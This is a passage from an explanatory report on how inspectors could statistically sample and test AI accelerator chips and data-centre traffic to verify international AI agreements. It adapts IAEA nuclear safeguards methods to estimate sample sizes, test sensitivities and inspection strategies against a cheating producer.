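| PaLM | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla design with 280 billion parameters (projected) | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 | 77,200 |
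| Chinchilla design with 1 trillion parameters (projected) | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |

The results follow the same pattern as the earlier table. A hundred times as many chips require about a hundred times as many inspections, and a run thirteen times larger requires about a thirteenth as many.

Shavit also asked how large a worldwide inspectorate would have to be. If there were ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, detecting a run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its completion would take roughly 232,000 inspections a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector per year, that would require about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Ten million chips was more than five times Shavit's figure for the world stock in 2022, but it is only half the present stock of about 20 million.

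Baker used almost the same formula, without the fingerprints, and noted that it is slightly conservative because it assumes sampling with replacement. He considered a violation involving 10,000 to 100,000 chips and assumed a world stock of 2.5 billion, a deliberately high number. Inspectors would then have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of detection. Baker compared this with a rough estimate that IAEA inspectors examine 140,000 items a year during inventories. He concluded that inspecting chips would be less than ten times as burdensome as the IAEA's inspections, relative to the size of the world economy.

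Baker's estimate becomes much smaller with a more realistic stock of chips. If the world has 20 million chips and 10,000 altered ones would be a violation, the altered share is 0.05% and the required sample is 4,605 chips. At Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips per inspector per year, five inspectors could check that sample in a year. If a violation meant 100,000 altered chips, the sample would be about 460.

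Shavit's figure of 232,000 is about fifty times larger than 4,605, almost entirely because the two inspections are meant to find different things. Shavit's prohibited run needs only about 1,300 chips, so the share of chips to be detected is about four times smaller, even though the stock is half the size. The inspections also have to happen every month, because the aim is to find a run within 30 days, and that multiplies the work by twelve. Chips that happen to have saved no fingerprint account for the remaining 5%. An inspector who only wants to know whether a required feature is still intact could do one round a year, if the parties can accept learning of a violation up to a year late.

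Drawing a sample of 4,605 chips from the world's stock would be much harder than testing it. If the altered chips were among the millions without a known owner, inspectors would not find them, however many other chips they tested. This is a good reason to test chips before they leave the factory.

### What a clean sample shows

An inspector who tests 230 chips has a 90% chance of finding an altered chip if 10,000 exist. If the inspector finds none, the probability that the producer complied is not necessarily 90%, because it also depends on how likely cheating was to begin with.

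If 500 of 1,000 producers have each altered 10,000 chips and the other 500 have altered none, inspection catches about 450 of the cheats and misses 50. The honest producers all pass, so 550 producers have clean samples, and 50 of those, or 9%, are cheating. If 900 are cheating, about 90 of them pass along with the 100 honest producers, and a producer with a clean sample has a 47% chance of being a cheat. If only ten are cheating, the chance is about 0.1%. In each case, a clean sample divides the odds of cheating by ten. But the inspector can't work out the odds before inspection from the sample, and two governments that distrust each other are unlikely to agree on them.

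This slip is easy to make, and Shavit makes it in an appendix by treating the probability of detection as the probability with which an inspector can be certain that no prohibited run took place. Wendelberger describes more careful wording that Los Alamos National Laboratory uses for its own nuclear inventory. When a sample for the most sensitive category shows no defects, the laboratory states "at a 95% confidence level" that at least 97% of the items are good. Confidence here describes the sampling method. If 3% or more of the items were defective, a sample of that size would show no defects at most 5% of the time. The equivalent statement in the example is that the inspector has 90% confidence that fewer than 10,000 of the million chips are altered.

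Even in that form, the statement is weaker than it may sound, because "fewer than 10,000" includes numbers of altered chips that the inspection would probably have missed. If the producer had altered 1,000 chips, a sample of 230 would have included at least one about 21% of the time. If it had altered 100, the figure would have been about 2%. A clean sample is fairly good evidence against a violation of the size the sample was designed to detect, strong evidence against a much larger one, and almost no evidence that the producer altered nothing.

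The same 230 clean tests also give 99% confidence that fewer than about 20,000 chips are altered, and 50% confidence that fewer than about 3,000 are. All of these statements are correct, so someone could choose whichever one would reassure or alarm the public. The parties should therefore agree on the violation size and the detection probability before anyone draws the sample, and inspectors should report the result in those terms.

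## Allowing for tests that miss altered chips

A sample of 230 chips gives the inspector a 90% chance of detection only if the test flags every altered chip in the sample. Real tests miss some, and a test's sensitivity, q, is the chance that it flags an altered chip. Nuclear inspectors also account for missed detections. Annadevula, Aghara and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic Approach to Inspection Evaluation*, split the detection probability into the chance that inspectors select a defective item and the chance that their measurement then identifies it.

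A chip drawn at random has a d/N chance of being altered, and the test flags an altered chip with probability q, so each draw has a qd/N chance of raising an alarm. The chance of at least one alarm in n draws is

p = 1 − (1 − qd/N)ⁿ

In the hypothetical example, the required sample rises from 230 chips to 460 if the test catches half of the altered chips it examines (q = 0.5), and to 2,302 if it catches a tenth (q = 0.1). Halving the test's sensitivity increases the required sample as much as halving the number of altered chips.

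The IAEA's version of the formula changes in a similar way. An altered chip escapes unless inspectors both select it and flag it, so the chance that all d altered chips escape is about (1 − qn/N)ᵈ. This version makes it easier to see what happens when only a few chips are altered. If a producer had altered ten and q were 0.1, testing all million chips once would give only a 65% chance of an alarm.

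### When a larger sample doesn't help

Both formulas assume that the test misses altered chips independently of one another. Suppose that a test flagged half of the altered chips in trials. It might have an even chance of flagging any altered chip, or it might always find half of the kinds of alteration in the trials and never find the rest. The average sensitivity is 0.5 in both cases, so the formula recommends 460 tests either way.

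If the test misses altered chips at random, 460 tests give the intended 90% chance of detection. If it always misses certain kinds of alteration, 460 tests give a 99% chance of detecting the other kinds and no chance of detecting those. A producer choosing at random between detectable and undetectable kinds would escape about half the time, however many chips the inspector tested. A producer that knew which kinds the test misses would use one of them and always escape.

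The inspector should assume that the producer does know, because the producer can study the inspection plan and may be able to buy the same equipment. The formula should therefore use the test's lowest sensitivity to any kind of alteration that would defeat the governance feature. If the test cannot detect one such kind, q and the detection probability are both zero for that kind.

Keeping some tests secret could help. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the parties might open some technical details to public scrutiny and keep others confidential, so that both known and unknown mechanisms deter cheating. But raising q in the formula because some tests are secret would be unwise, since the inspector can't tell whether the producer has learned about them.

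Blind trials are a better basis for an estimate. One team alters some chips and mixes them with sound ones, and another team tests them all without knowing which are which. If the test flags all 29 of 29 chips altered in the same way, the inspector can be 95% confident that its sensitivity to that kind of alteration is at least 0.9. (A test with a sensitivity of 0.9 would flag all 29 only about 4.7% of the time.) Retesting any missed chips would show whether the misses were random errors or a consistent failure to detect that kind of alteration. Even good trials cover only the alterations the first team thought of, so the test's true worst-case sensitivity may be lower than any measured in the trials.

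### How nuclear inspectors combine quick and accurate measurements

Inspectors can find an empty container with a quick instrument, but finding a small shortfall takes laboratory analysis, which is too slow to use on every container. In *Attributes Mode Sampling Schemes for International Material Accountancy Verification*, Sanborn of Brookhaven National Laboratory combined many low-accuracy measurements with a few high-accuracy ones and proved that the combination achieves the desired detection probability. Some of the samples were considerably smaller than those from earlier methods. Sanborn then extended the scheme to any number of instruments in *Multi-Level Attributes Sampling Schemes for Material Accountancy Verification*.

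Lu and colleagues set out a multi-level calculation of this kind that is consistent with the IAEA's methods. It is easiest to follow with numbers, such as those of the fuel plant in the IAEA's manual, where inspectors want a 95% chance of detecting the loss of 1,500 kilograms of uranium from 12,000 containers of 20 kilograms each. Suppose they have three instruments with standard deviations of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, and use the usual alarm threshold of three standard deviations. (These accuracies are assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.)

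1. The inspectors start with the crudest theft, in which a diverter empties 75 containers. As before, this takes a sample of 470. Any of the instruments would notice an empty container.
2. They then work out how often the quick instrument would miss a smaller theft. If a fraction γ is missing from a container and the instrument's standard deviation is σ, the chance of no alarm is Φ(3 − γ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The quick instrument would miss a 50% shortfall about 2% of the time and a 30% shortfall half the time.
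3. Next they find the theft that requires the most measurements with the second instrument. It is a shortfall of about 30%, for which the diverter has to raid 250 containers. The quick instrument leaves a 50% chance of a miss, and the second has to reduce this to 5%. That takes about 110 containers, which come out of the original 470.
4. They repeat the calculation for thefts that the second instrument may miss. The worst is a shortfall of about 3% in each of 2,500 containers, and covering it takes about 11 measurements with the best instrument.

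The final plan has 360 quick measurements, 99 with the second instrument and 11 with the best. Fewer measurements are needed with the more accurate instruments because a thief who takes less from each container has to take from more of them. In this plant, the best instrument is accurate enough to detect even a theft spread across every container, which would take 0.6% from each, so the plan doesn't need a fourth instrument.

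The calculation cautiously assumes that errors are systematic, meaning that every reading from an instrument is off by the same amount, as might happen after a bad calibration. The quick instrument then flags either all the containers with a 30% shortfall or none of them. The 360 quick measurements would include seven or eight of those containers on average, and if the errors were independent, the chance that none of them raised an alarm would be only about 2%. Lu and colleagues calculate both cases and call independent errors the less conservative assumption. A blind spot in a chip test acts like a systematic error, because a test that misses one chip with a certain alteration also misses the others.

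### A three-level plan for chips

The nuclear scheme saves money because a diverter who steals small amounts has to steal many times. This saving doesn't carry over to a governance feature that acts as a lock, because a chip whose lock is disabled by a tiny circuit change is as useful to the producer as a chip with no lock. The producer needs 10,000 altered chips either way. The inspector therefore can't rely on a few runs of the most expensive test, and needs about as many runs as with a cheap test of equal sensitivity.

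A usage meter is closer to the nuclear case, because a producer that lowers each reading by only 1% has to alter all million chips, and a few careful tests could reveal the change. For a lock, a plan with the same 90% target might combine three tests as follows. The costs and sensitivities are illustrative assumptions, not estimates.

| Test | What it is there to find | Assumed sensitivity | Assumed cost per chip | Chips tested | Total cost |
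|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional and attestation check | Missing or disabled features, unapproved firmware | 0.9 | $20 | 255 | $5,100 |
| Electrical test | Circuit changes that affect the chip's signals | 0.5 | $500 | 460 | $230,000 |
| Layer-by-layer imaging | Other circuit changes | 0.9 | $50,000 | 255 | $12,750,000 |

In the first test, inspectors try out the feature and ask the chip for an attestation, a cryptographically signed report of the firmware it is running. In the second, they measure the chip's electrical signals and compare them with those of a "golden chip" they already know to be sound. In the third, a laboratory strips the chip one layer at a time and photographs each under an electron microscope.

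Imaging accounts for 98% of the $13 million total. It also destroys the 255 chips, which would add another $7.7 million at an assumed price of $30,000 each. The combined cost is less than 0.1% of the value of a million such chips, so the parties to a serious agreement could probably afford it, though laboratory capacity may be a tighter limit than money.

On these assumptions, imaging would also find the changes that the electrical test is meant to find, so the inspector could omit the electrical test and still have a 90% chance of detecting 10,000 altered chips. The electrical test becomes valuable when the inspector wants to detect a smaller number. A 90% chance of detecting 1,000 chips with altered signals would require 4,604 electrical tests, costing $2.3 million, or imaging 2,558 chips, costing $128 million. The tests are best compared by cost divided by sensitivity, which is $1,000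 for the electrical test and about $56,000 for imaging. A cheap test that misses half of the altered chips can therefore be very good value, provided that its misses are independent.

But if some alterations are visible only in images, no number of electrical tests can make up for too little imaging. If the laboratory could image only 100 chips, the chance of detecting at least one of 10,000 chips with such an alteration would be about 60%. A producer could choose that alteration, so the detection probability for the whole plan would also be about 60%.

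Inspectors should also run the two cheaper tests on each chip before sending it for imaging. This adds little to the cost, and if the images show that the chip was sound, its electrical measurements can serve as a reference for other chips. Without a procedure like this, the inspector would have to take the producer's word that the golden chip was sound.

### What imaging has found so far

The best-known measurement of imaging's sensitivity comes from *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, which researchers at Ruhr University Bochum, the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy and other institutions presented in 2023. Innovations-report's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes the study's design and results. One researcher had designed several chips during his doctorate and had them manufactured, so the team had both the chips and the original plans. They could not alter the finished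 chips, so he made small changes to the plans instead. The others, without knowing what he had changed or where, took several thousand electron microscope images of the chips' lowest layers and used an algorithm to look for differences from the plans.

The team found 37 of the 40 changes in chips from four generations of manufacturing technology, known as 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. The three changes they missed were subtle ones at 28 nanometres, the most advanced generation. Their algorithm also flagged about 500 unchanged standard cells, the small blocks of circuitry that carry out logical operations, out of more than 1.5 million.

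Overall, the team found 37 of the 40 changes, a sensitivity of 92.5%, which would raise the inspector's sample from 230 chips to 248. The result at 28 nanometres is more relevant to modern chips. If each generation had ten of the 40 changes, the team found seven of the ten at 28 nanometres, and the inspector would need to sample 328 chips. Ten changes are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from 35% to 93%, and at the lower end the inspector would need 657 chips.

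Even these figures assume that the misses were independent, and the study suggests that some may have been. A speck of dust or a hair could hide a whole row of cells on the 28-nanometre chip, but dust would probably fall somewhere else on the next one. The researchers expect that a clean room, a microscope designed for chips and better algorithms would improve the results. But if the three missed changes were too subtle for the method, imaging more chips in the same way would miss them again, and the worst-case sensitivity would be zero. Finding out would require imaging the same changes repeatedly.

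Inspecting a current accelerator would be a much larger task. The researchers inspected an area of about two square millimetres, while an H100 covers about 814 and its circuits are several manufacturing generations finer than 28 nanometres. The study produced about one false positive in every 3,000 cells. At that rate, an accelerator with a billion cells (an assumed round number) would produce more than 300,000 false flags, which would need checking before inspectors could treat any as an alarm.

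The experiment was also easier than a treaty inspection in one respect, because the researchers knew their original plans were genuine, while an inspector would have to rely on plans from the producer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore divides the work into two checks. Inspectors first confirm that the manufactured layout matches the claimed layout, and then that the claimed layout corresponds to the claimed logical design. For the second check, they could reconstruct the circuit from the images, as companies already do in patent disputes and when investigating faulty chips. They could also rerun the software that turned the design into a layout, but modern design software can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for one chip and may not produce the same layout twice.

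Researchers are still working on reconstruction. *A Review of IC Logical Reverse Engineering Techniques* (Xu, Franck and Pagliarini, 2026) traces its development from manual analysis to graph theory and machine learning, and identifies several problems that nobody has yet addressed. Baker, Kulp and colleagues also say that matching a scanned layout to its design is an open research problem.

### Making imaging faster and cheaper

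Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, with features measured in nanometres, so imaging one in full could take too long for an inspection to be useful. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes several ways to speed up the imaging, all at extra expense. A laboratory could examine several chips at once, or scan each layer with many electron beams. It could also strip copies of the chip, each down to a different layer, and scan all the layers at the same time.

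Using different copies for different layers can greatly increase the number of chips inspectors need in a random sample, because the copies may not be identical. Suppose that an alteration shows up on only one layer out of 100 and that the scan never misses it. Inspectors who scan all the layers of 230 chips make 23,000 scans and have a 90% chance of finding one of the 10,000 altered chips. If they scan one randomly chosen layer of each chip instead, they will usually miss the altered layer, and the sensitivity falls to 0.01. For the same 90% chance, they would need 23,025 chips. They would do almost the same amount of scanning but destroy a hundred times as many chips, worth about $690 million at the assumed price. Using many beams on each chip avoids this problem.

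Another option in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is to scan only certain components, such as a known security module. If the module took up a small part of the chip, this could save a lot of time and let inspectors image more chips for the same money. But the test would miss any changes elsewhere on the chip. Inspectors would also need to look at some of the circuitry around the module to confirm that it controls the rest of the chip and is not a decoy.

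The designer of a sampling plan therefore chooses how much of each chip to examine, as well as how many chips. Earlier methods for nuclear measurements took the accuracy of two kinds of measurement as given. Franklin (1986), in *Sampling Plans in Attribute Mode with Multiple Levels of Precision*, let the designer choose how many levels of measurement to have, how precise each should be and how many items to measure at each.

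The cost of inspecting a chip precisely varies by layer. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) cites an estimate that high-quality imaging of the contact layer, which joins the transistors to the wiring above, costs 16 times as much as imaging a metal wiring layer. On a chip with 16 metal layers, skipping the contact layer would roughly halve the total cost of imaging the contact and metal layers. But if a producer could defeat the governance feature with a change visible only in the contact layer, the inspection would miss it. The estimate is old, so an inspector would need current prices, but the same trade-off would apply.

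### Combining techniques with different blind spots

No published test has a reliable estimate of its worst-case sensitivity for a modern accelerator. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) surveyed ways to verify chips from design through manufacturing and concluded that no single technique is sufficient. They recommend combining several layers of defence, with the strongest assurance for the chips and production steps where a successful attack would do the most damage.

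Combining tests helps most when they miss different alterations. If two tests each miss half of the altered chips, and their misses are independent, together they miss a quarter. If neither test can detect a particular alteration, using both still gives a sensitivity of zero for that alteration. An inspector choosing a second test should therefore consider which alterations the first cannot detect. A mediocre test that detects some of those may be more useful than an excellent test that also misses them.

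Some of the additional evidence could come from overseeing the manufacturing process, which Baker, Kulp and colleagues suggest doing alongside or instead of imaging a random sample of chips. An interviewee who had worked in hardware manufacturing told them that many people in a company would normally know about a change to an existing chip's masks, the patterns used to print its circuits. Such changes usually need several approvals and leave a paper trail. Interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers might therefore reveal an alteration that laboratory tests miss. Their chance of success is hard to quantify, particularly if a state limits the work to a few people and watches them closely.

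### Doing without trusted chips

Some researchers would avoid the problem by treating the accelerators as untrusted and monitoring them from outside. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway that records everything entering or leaving a data centre. The paper cites Ilhan and colleagues' findings as a reason for designing the gateway so that both sides don't have to trust the same processor.

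The gateway computes hashes, short fingerprints that change if the data changes, of the traffic. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. Passive optical splitters, which copy a light signal without processing it, let each side check what the gateway sends. The inspector can later pick hashes at random and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility, where the parties check it against the declared work. The inspector therefore samples records instead of chips. Using the same formula as for chips with a perfect test, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of revealing that an operator had misreported one record in a thousand.

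They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also describes advantages of external devices. Inspectors could add some of them to existing data centres, and their makers could design them for security from the start. If inspectors found a flaw, they might be able to replace the devices instead of the accelerators.

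The scheme would still need physical security. The gateway has to be the data centre's only link to the outside, so the parties would have to rule out hidden radio transmitters and signals sent through the power lines. Cankaya and colleagues leave this monitoring to others. They also have not yet validated the whole design by experiment, and they recommend that specialists try to break it.

The inspector must also be able to repeat the declared computations and get matching results. AI models running on accelerators can produce slightly different outputs from the same inputs, and an operator could hide information in the differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the operator of a data centre with 200,000 accelerators working at full capacity could smuggle out about 40 megabits a second in this way, enough to extract a one-terabyte model in less than three days. They regard this leak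 as the main remaining problem, though more reproducible software could reduce it.

A gateway at the edge of the data centre is meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving, but it does not directly prevent the work itself. Detecting the work would require more devices, placed between the accelerators. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the most thorough version would mean redesigning some of the hardware that connects the chips, and keeping the margin of error small could require a device for every accelerator, or millions in all. Inspectors could use far fewer devices if they accepted a larger margin, but they might then miss 10,000 misused accelerators in a data centre of 700,000, since these would be only 1.4% of the total.

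Finally, these devices work only where someone has installed them. Cankaya and colleagues leave undeclared computing outside the scope of their design. If a producer shipped altered chips to a secret data centre, no gateway would record what they did. The parties would need a reliable way to track every chip from the factory, or a governance feature that still worked without monitoring. Relying on the feature would again require testing chips.

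## Using measurements instead of pass-or-fail tests

The plans described so far judge each sampled chip separately, as sound or altered. They work badly when someone makes the same change to every item and the change is too small to notice in any one of them. For nuclear material, the IAEA handles this problem with variables sampling, which tests the combined result of many measurements.

*The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards* (Burr, Krieger and colleagues, 2016) shows why this is necessary with an example. A store holds 200 items, each containing one kilogram of plutonium. A diverter who wants 8 kilograms, one significant quantity, can take 40 grams from every item. Errors in comparing an inspector's measurement with the operator's record have a standard deviation of about 5%, so a 4% loss looks like ordinary error. At the usual threshold of three standard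 deviations, an item missing 40 grams would raise an alarm only about 1.3% of the time. If inspectors measured 22 items and judged each separately, they would have about a 25% chance of at least one alarm.

### The difference statistic

Inspectors can do much better with the same 22 measurements by adding up the gaps. For each sampled item they subtract their own measurement, I, from the operator's declared value, O. They average the differences over the n sampled items and multiply by the number of items in the stratum, N:

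D = N × (sum of (O − I)) ÷ n

The result, called the difference statistic, estimates how much material is missing from the whole stratum. If the operator is honest, D varies around zero because of measurement error. When the errors do not depend on the size of the item, its variance is

σ_D² = N² × (σ_R²/n + σ_S²)

Here σ_R and σ_S are the standard deviations of the random and systematic errors, respectively. Each includes errors from both the operator's and the inspector's instruments.

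In the plutonium store, 22 measurements give D a standard deviation of about 2.4 kilograms. An inspector who accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm sets the threshold at 1.645 standard deviations, or just under 4 kilograms. If 8 kilograms are missing, D will exceed that about 95% of the time. In general, the chance of detecting a loss of M is

p = Φ(M/σ_D − 1.645)

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. A threshold of three standard deviations would reduce false alarms to about one in 740, but would also cut the chance of detection to 63%.

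The IAEA's 1982 manual cites a proof that D is the best possible test when the operator has falsified every item by the same amount. Nobody had found the exact solution for unequal amounts, but the manual recommends D in that case too.

### Random and systematic error

A random error differs for each measurement, so positive and negative errors tend to cancel as the sample grows. A systematic error is the same for every measurement. If a scale reads 3 grams heavy, a thousand weighings will give a very precise average that is still 3 grams too high. This is why n divides only the first term in the variance.

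Systematic errors add only about one kilogram to the uncertainty in the plutonium store, but they can do much more damage elsewhere. In an example from the IAEA's manual, a plant makes mixed uranium and plutonium fuel, and systematic errors alone give D a standard deviation of 4.9 kilograms. However many items inspectors measure there, they cannot raise their chance of detecting an 8-kilogram loss much above 50% unless they accept more false alarms.

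Some systematic errors last only for one calibration or affect only one laboratory, and inspectors can reduce these by dividing the work among several calibrations or laboratories. In another of the manual's examples, sending samples to several laboratories instead of one cut the variance from such errors by more than half. Inspectors also need to know how large their errors are before they can set a threshold, which they estimate from earlier inspections. Burr and colleagues found that two inspection periods with two paired measurements each were too few for a useful estimate.

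### Turning a measurement into a verdict on each item

A plan built only around D can miss some diversions. At the fuel plant with 12,000 containers of 20 kilograms, inspectors want a 95% chance of detecting the loss of 1,500 kilograms. The manual's plan needs only eight accurate measurements in this stratum to detect a loss spread thinly over the plant. But if the quick instrument detects only shortfalls above 20%, a diverter could take slightly less than that from each of about 375 containers. Eight measurements would include at least one of those containers only 22% of the time.

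Inspectors close the gap by also using the accurate instrument to judge containers one at a time. They measure a container, compare the difference between the measured and declared values with a threshold, and record a pass or a fail. The IAEA calls this the variables tester in the attributes mode. The sample size formula is the same as for empty containers, but with 375 defective items instead of 75, so the sample is 96 containers instead of 470. Inspectors calculate the sample size for both uses of the accurate instrument and take the larger. Here they would make 96 accurate measurements and could calculate D from the same data.

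Burr and colleagues compared the two ways of analysing measurements in a store where the errors were larger. When the operator had falsified 10 of 200 items by 8 kilograms each, judging 30 measurements one at a time had a 65% chance of detecting it, while D had a 27% chance. (The paper gives these two figures the other way round, but its inputs and conclusion fit the order used here.) D did better in their versions with 30 or 40 falsified items, though both methods then had a low chance of detection.

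### What simulations found about detection

The IAEA's calculations usually assume that a diverter takes the same amount from each raided item and that instrument errors follow a normal distribution. Gazze, Aghara and colleagues tested both assumptions by simulating inspections in *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions Via Stochastic Simulation* (2021). Their model first reproduced the IAEA's results. When they dropped the assumption of equal amounts, the effectiveness of partial-defect measurements became considerably more complicated. They also measured how one instrument responded as plates were removed from real fuel elements, and used the resulting curve in the simulation instead of the normal distribution.

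A companion study gives numbers. Joyce, Annadevula and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Model Simulation for Evaluation Of Spent Fuel Pond Inventory Verification Sampling*, simulated a pond of 2,500 used fuel assemblies, each with 96 fuel pins and 2 kilograms of plutonium. A diverter needs 384 pins to get 8 kilograms. Inspectors make 25 measurements with an instrument that notices a single missing pin, 65 with one that notices when about 30% are gone, and 10 with one that notices only an assembly with no pins left. Joyce and colleagues found that the chance of detection was lowest, at 13%, when the diverter took 28 pins from each of 14 assemblies. The other rows follow from the same inputs:

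| Pins taken from each assembly | Assemblies raided | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 4 | 15% |
| 29 | 14 | 40% |
| 28 | 14 | 13% |
| 1 | 384 | 98% |

Taking 29 pins per assembly instead of 28 triples the risk of detection, because the second instrument can then detect the loss. The diverter's best choice is therefore to take as much from each item as possible while staying below an instrument's threshold, rather than to take everything from a few items or spread the theft as thinly as possible. Real instruments respond more gradually, so the risk would rise less sharply between 28 and 29 pins.

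Joyce and colleagues also simulated an unequal theft from a pond of 2,000 assemblies, under an inspection plan designed for a 50% chance of detection. The diverter took 30 pins from each of ten assemblies and four from each of another 21. The chance of detection was about 91%, so mixing the two schemes was a mistake for the diverter in this case. The simulation also revealed an error in an earlier calculation, which had suggested that the order of the measurements affects the result. Joyce and colleagues then proved that the order has no effect for thefts of this type.

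### Which properties of a chip to measure

Variables sampling suits chip properties that have a declared value and could differ from it slightly. An agreement might limit a chip's speed or the bandwidth of its links to other chips, or require a meter that counts its calculations. In each case, small deviations on every chip could add up to a serious violation. Removing or adding a circuit might also slightly change a chip's power draw and signal timing, so measuring these could help, but only as clues.

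Suppose, for illustration, that the power draw of unaltered chips of one model has a standard deviation of 2%, and that an alteration shifts a chip's power draw by 1%. No single measurement would reveal the change. But if the producer has altered every chip, the average shifts by the full 1%, and measuring about 35 chips gives a 90% chance of detection with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

If the producer has altered only 10,000 of the million chips, the average moves by 0.01%. Detecting a shift a hundred times smaller takes ten thousand times as many measurements, or about 340,000. Even that many would help little, because a calibration error of 0.01% would look the same as the violation. Calibration also matters when the shift is 1%. A systematic error with a standard deviation of 0.5% in the inspector's reference value for a sound chip would reduce the chance of detection with 35 measurements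 from 90% to about 50%, and no number of measurements could raise it above 64%.

This is difficult partly because the inspector has only one reference value for the whole chip model. IAEA inspectors compare each item with its own declared figure, so real differences between items cancel out. Making the producer record every chip's power draw would not achieve the same thing, because the producer could truthfully record the figure for an altered chip. A plant operator can't hide missing plutonium this way, since an honest record of the smaller amount would reveal the loss.

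Whole data centres offer a closer parallel to nuclear accounting. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using power meters and similar sensors to estimate how much computing a site has done, then checking that the declared work adds up to that total. This check would require reliably predicting how much power a given workload should draw, which Baker, Kulp and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

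Attributes sampling suits a lock better than averaging does, because a lock is either present or absent. Combining the result for one chip without a lock with those of 99 sound chips would only obscure the missing lock. Even if the test relies on a measurement, such as the time a chip takes to refuse an unauthorised job, the inspector would set a threshold and pass or fail each chip, as with the variables tester in the attributes mode.

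### Many small changes or a few large ones

A usage meter is the hardest case because the producer can cheat in either way. Suppose the producer wants to hide 1% of the computing done by a million equally busy chips, and the inspector checks 35 meters with a purely random measurement error of 2%. The inspector can test the average or compare each meter with a threshold of three standard deviations. Either method has about a 5% chance of a false alarm.

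| Altered meters | Undercount on each | Chance of an alarm from the average | Chance of an alarm from separate verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 91% | 20% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 76% | 97% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 33% | 33% |

The average is less reliable in the second row, although the total undercount is the same, because the result depends on how many altered meters happen to be in the sample. The IAEA's manual allows for this extra variation by assuming that a diversion could multiply the random variance of D by up to four. Sanborn (1981), in *Some Sample-Size Considerations in Material Accountancy Verification*, pointed out that this multiplier is awkward to choose because the diverter controls it, and described how to calculate a sample size that allows for a diverter who deliberately inflates the variance.

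Both methods do badly in the last row because a sample of 35 chips is unlikely to include any of the 10,000. With 230 measurements, judging each meter separately would give a 90% chance of finding a dead one, and the average of the same measurements would almost certainly reveal a 1% undercount on every chip. To keep the chance of a false alarm at about 5%, the inspector would have to raise the threshold for a single meter from three standard deviations to about 3.5, because at three, 230 sound meters would have a 27% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

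The choice between the methods depends mainly on the share of chips that the producer has to alter. For a 90% chance of detection, the approximate numbers of measurements are

testing the average: (2.93 × standard deviation ÷ (share altered × shift))²

separate verdicts: 2.3 ÷ (share altered × sensitivity)

The first formula assumes a 5% false alarm rate, no systematic error and little extra variation from the alterations themselves. If the share of altered chips halves, judging each chip separately takes twice as many measurements, while testing the average takes four times as many. Testing the average is therefore better when a serious violation requires a small change to most chips, provided the inspector can calibrate the instrument to an error much smaller than that change. When a producer can do serious harm with large changes to a few chips, as with a disabled lock, the inspector should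 judge each chip separately. For a meter, the inspector should take enough measurements to judge each chip separately and also test their average, which adds almost no work.

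## Dividing the tests when the producer chooses where to cheat

A producer that has decided to alter 10,000 chips must also choose which ones. It could take them all from one chip model, one factory or one month, and it will prefer the chips the inspector is least likely to test. The inspector knows this and can plan the tests accordingly.

In *Attributes Sampling*, Avenhaus and Canty (1996) write that random checks of reported data serve to detect illegal behaviour and to certify legal behaviour. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) treat such checks as a game because the party that reports the data can falsify them strategically. If the producer is certain to cheat, the game is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss. The inspector tries to maximise the probability of detection, and the producer tries to minimise it.

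This version doesn't require estimating how much the producer values success or fears punishment. Those affect whether it would cheat at all, which is a separate problem. In his foreword to *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020), Akira Okada points out that the best strategies in such zero-sum games depend only on technical quantities, such as detection probabilities. Two governments that disagree about a producer's motives could therefore still agree on how to divide the tests.

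### Why random selection is best among identical chips

Suppose first that all million chips are identical and the inspector can test 230. If the inspector picks them at random, with every set of 230 equally likely, it has a 90% chance of finding at least one of 10,000 altered chips, wherever the producer has put them. If the producer instead picks which 10,000 chips to alter at random, the inspector's chance is 90% whichever 230 it tests. Random sampling therefore guarantees the inspector 90%, and no other way of choosing 230 chips does better against a producer that picks at random.

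A predictable rule does much worse. If the inspector always tested the first 230 chips of the year, the producer could alter later ones and never be caught. A less obvious mistake is to test every 4,000th chip on the production list, starting from a random point among the first 4,000. This takes 250 tests and gives every chip the same 1 in 4,000 chance of selection. But a producer that knows the interval can alter chips 1 to 40, chips 4,001 to 4,040 and so on down the list, for a total of 10,000 altered chips. The inspector then detects the cheating only if the starting point is one of the first 40 chips, which has a probability of 1%. A random sample of 250 would have a 92% chance of including an altered chip.

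Each chip must therefore have an equal chance of being sampled, and the producer must also be unable to predict which chips will be sampled together.

### Dividing tests between unlike chips

Now suppose the million chips consist of 900,000 standard chips and 100,000 fast ones, each with three times the computing power of a standard chip. A serious violation takes 9,000 standard chips, 3,000 fast chips or a mixture with the same total power.

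If the producer alters 9,000 standard chips, or 1% of them, 230 tests give slightly more than a 90% chance of finding one. If it alters 3,000 fast chips, or 3% of them, 77 tests give about the same chance. But these sample sizes assume that the producer alters only one model. If it altered 4,500 standard chips and 1,500 fast ones, the inspector would have only about a 68% chance of finding an altered standard chip and about a 69% chance of finding an altered fast one.

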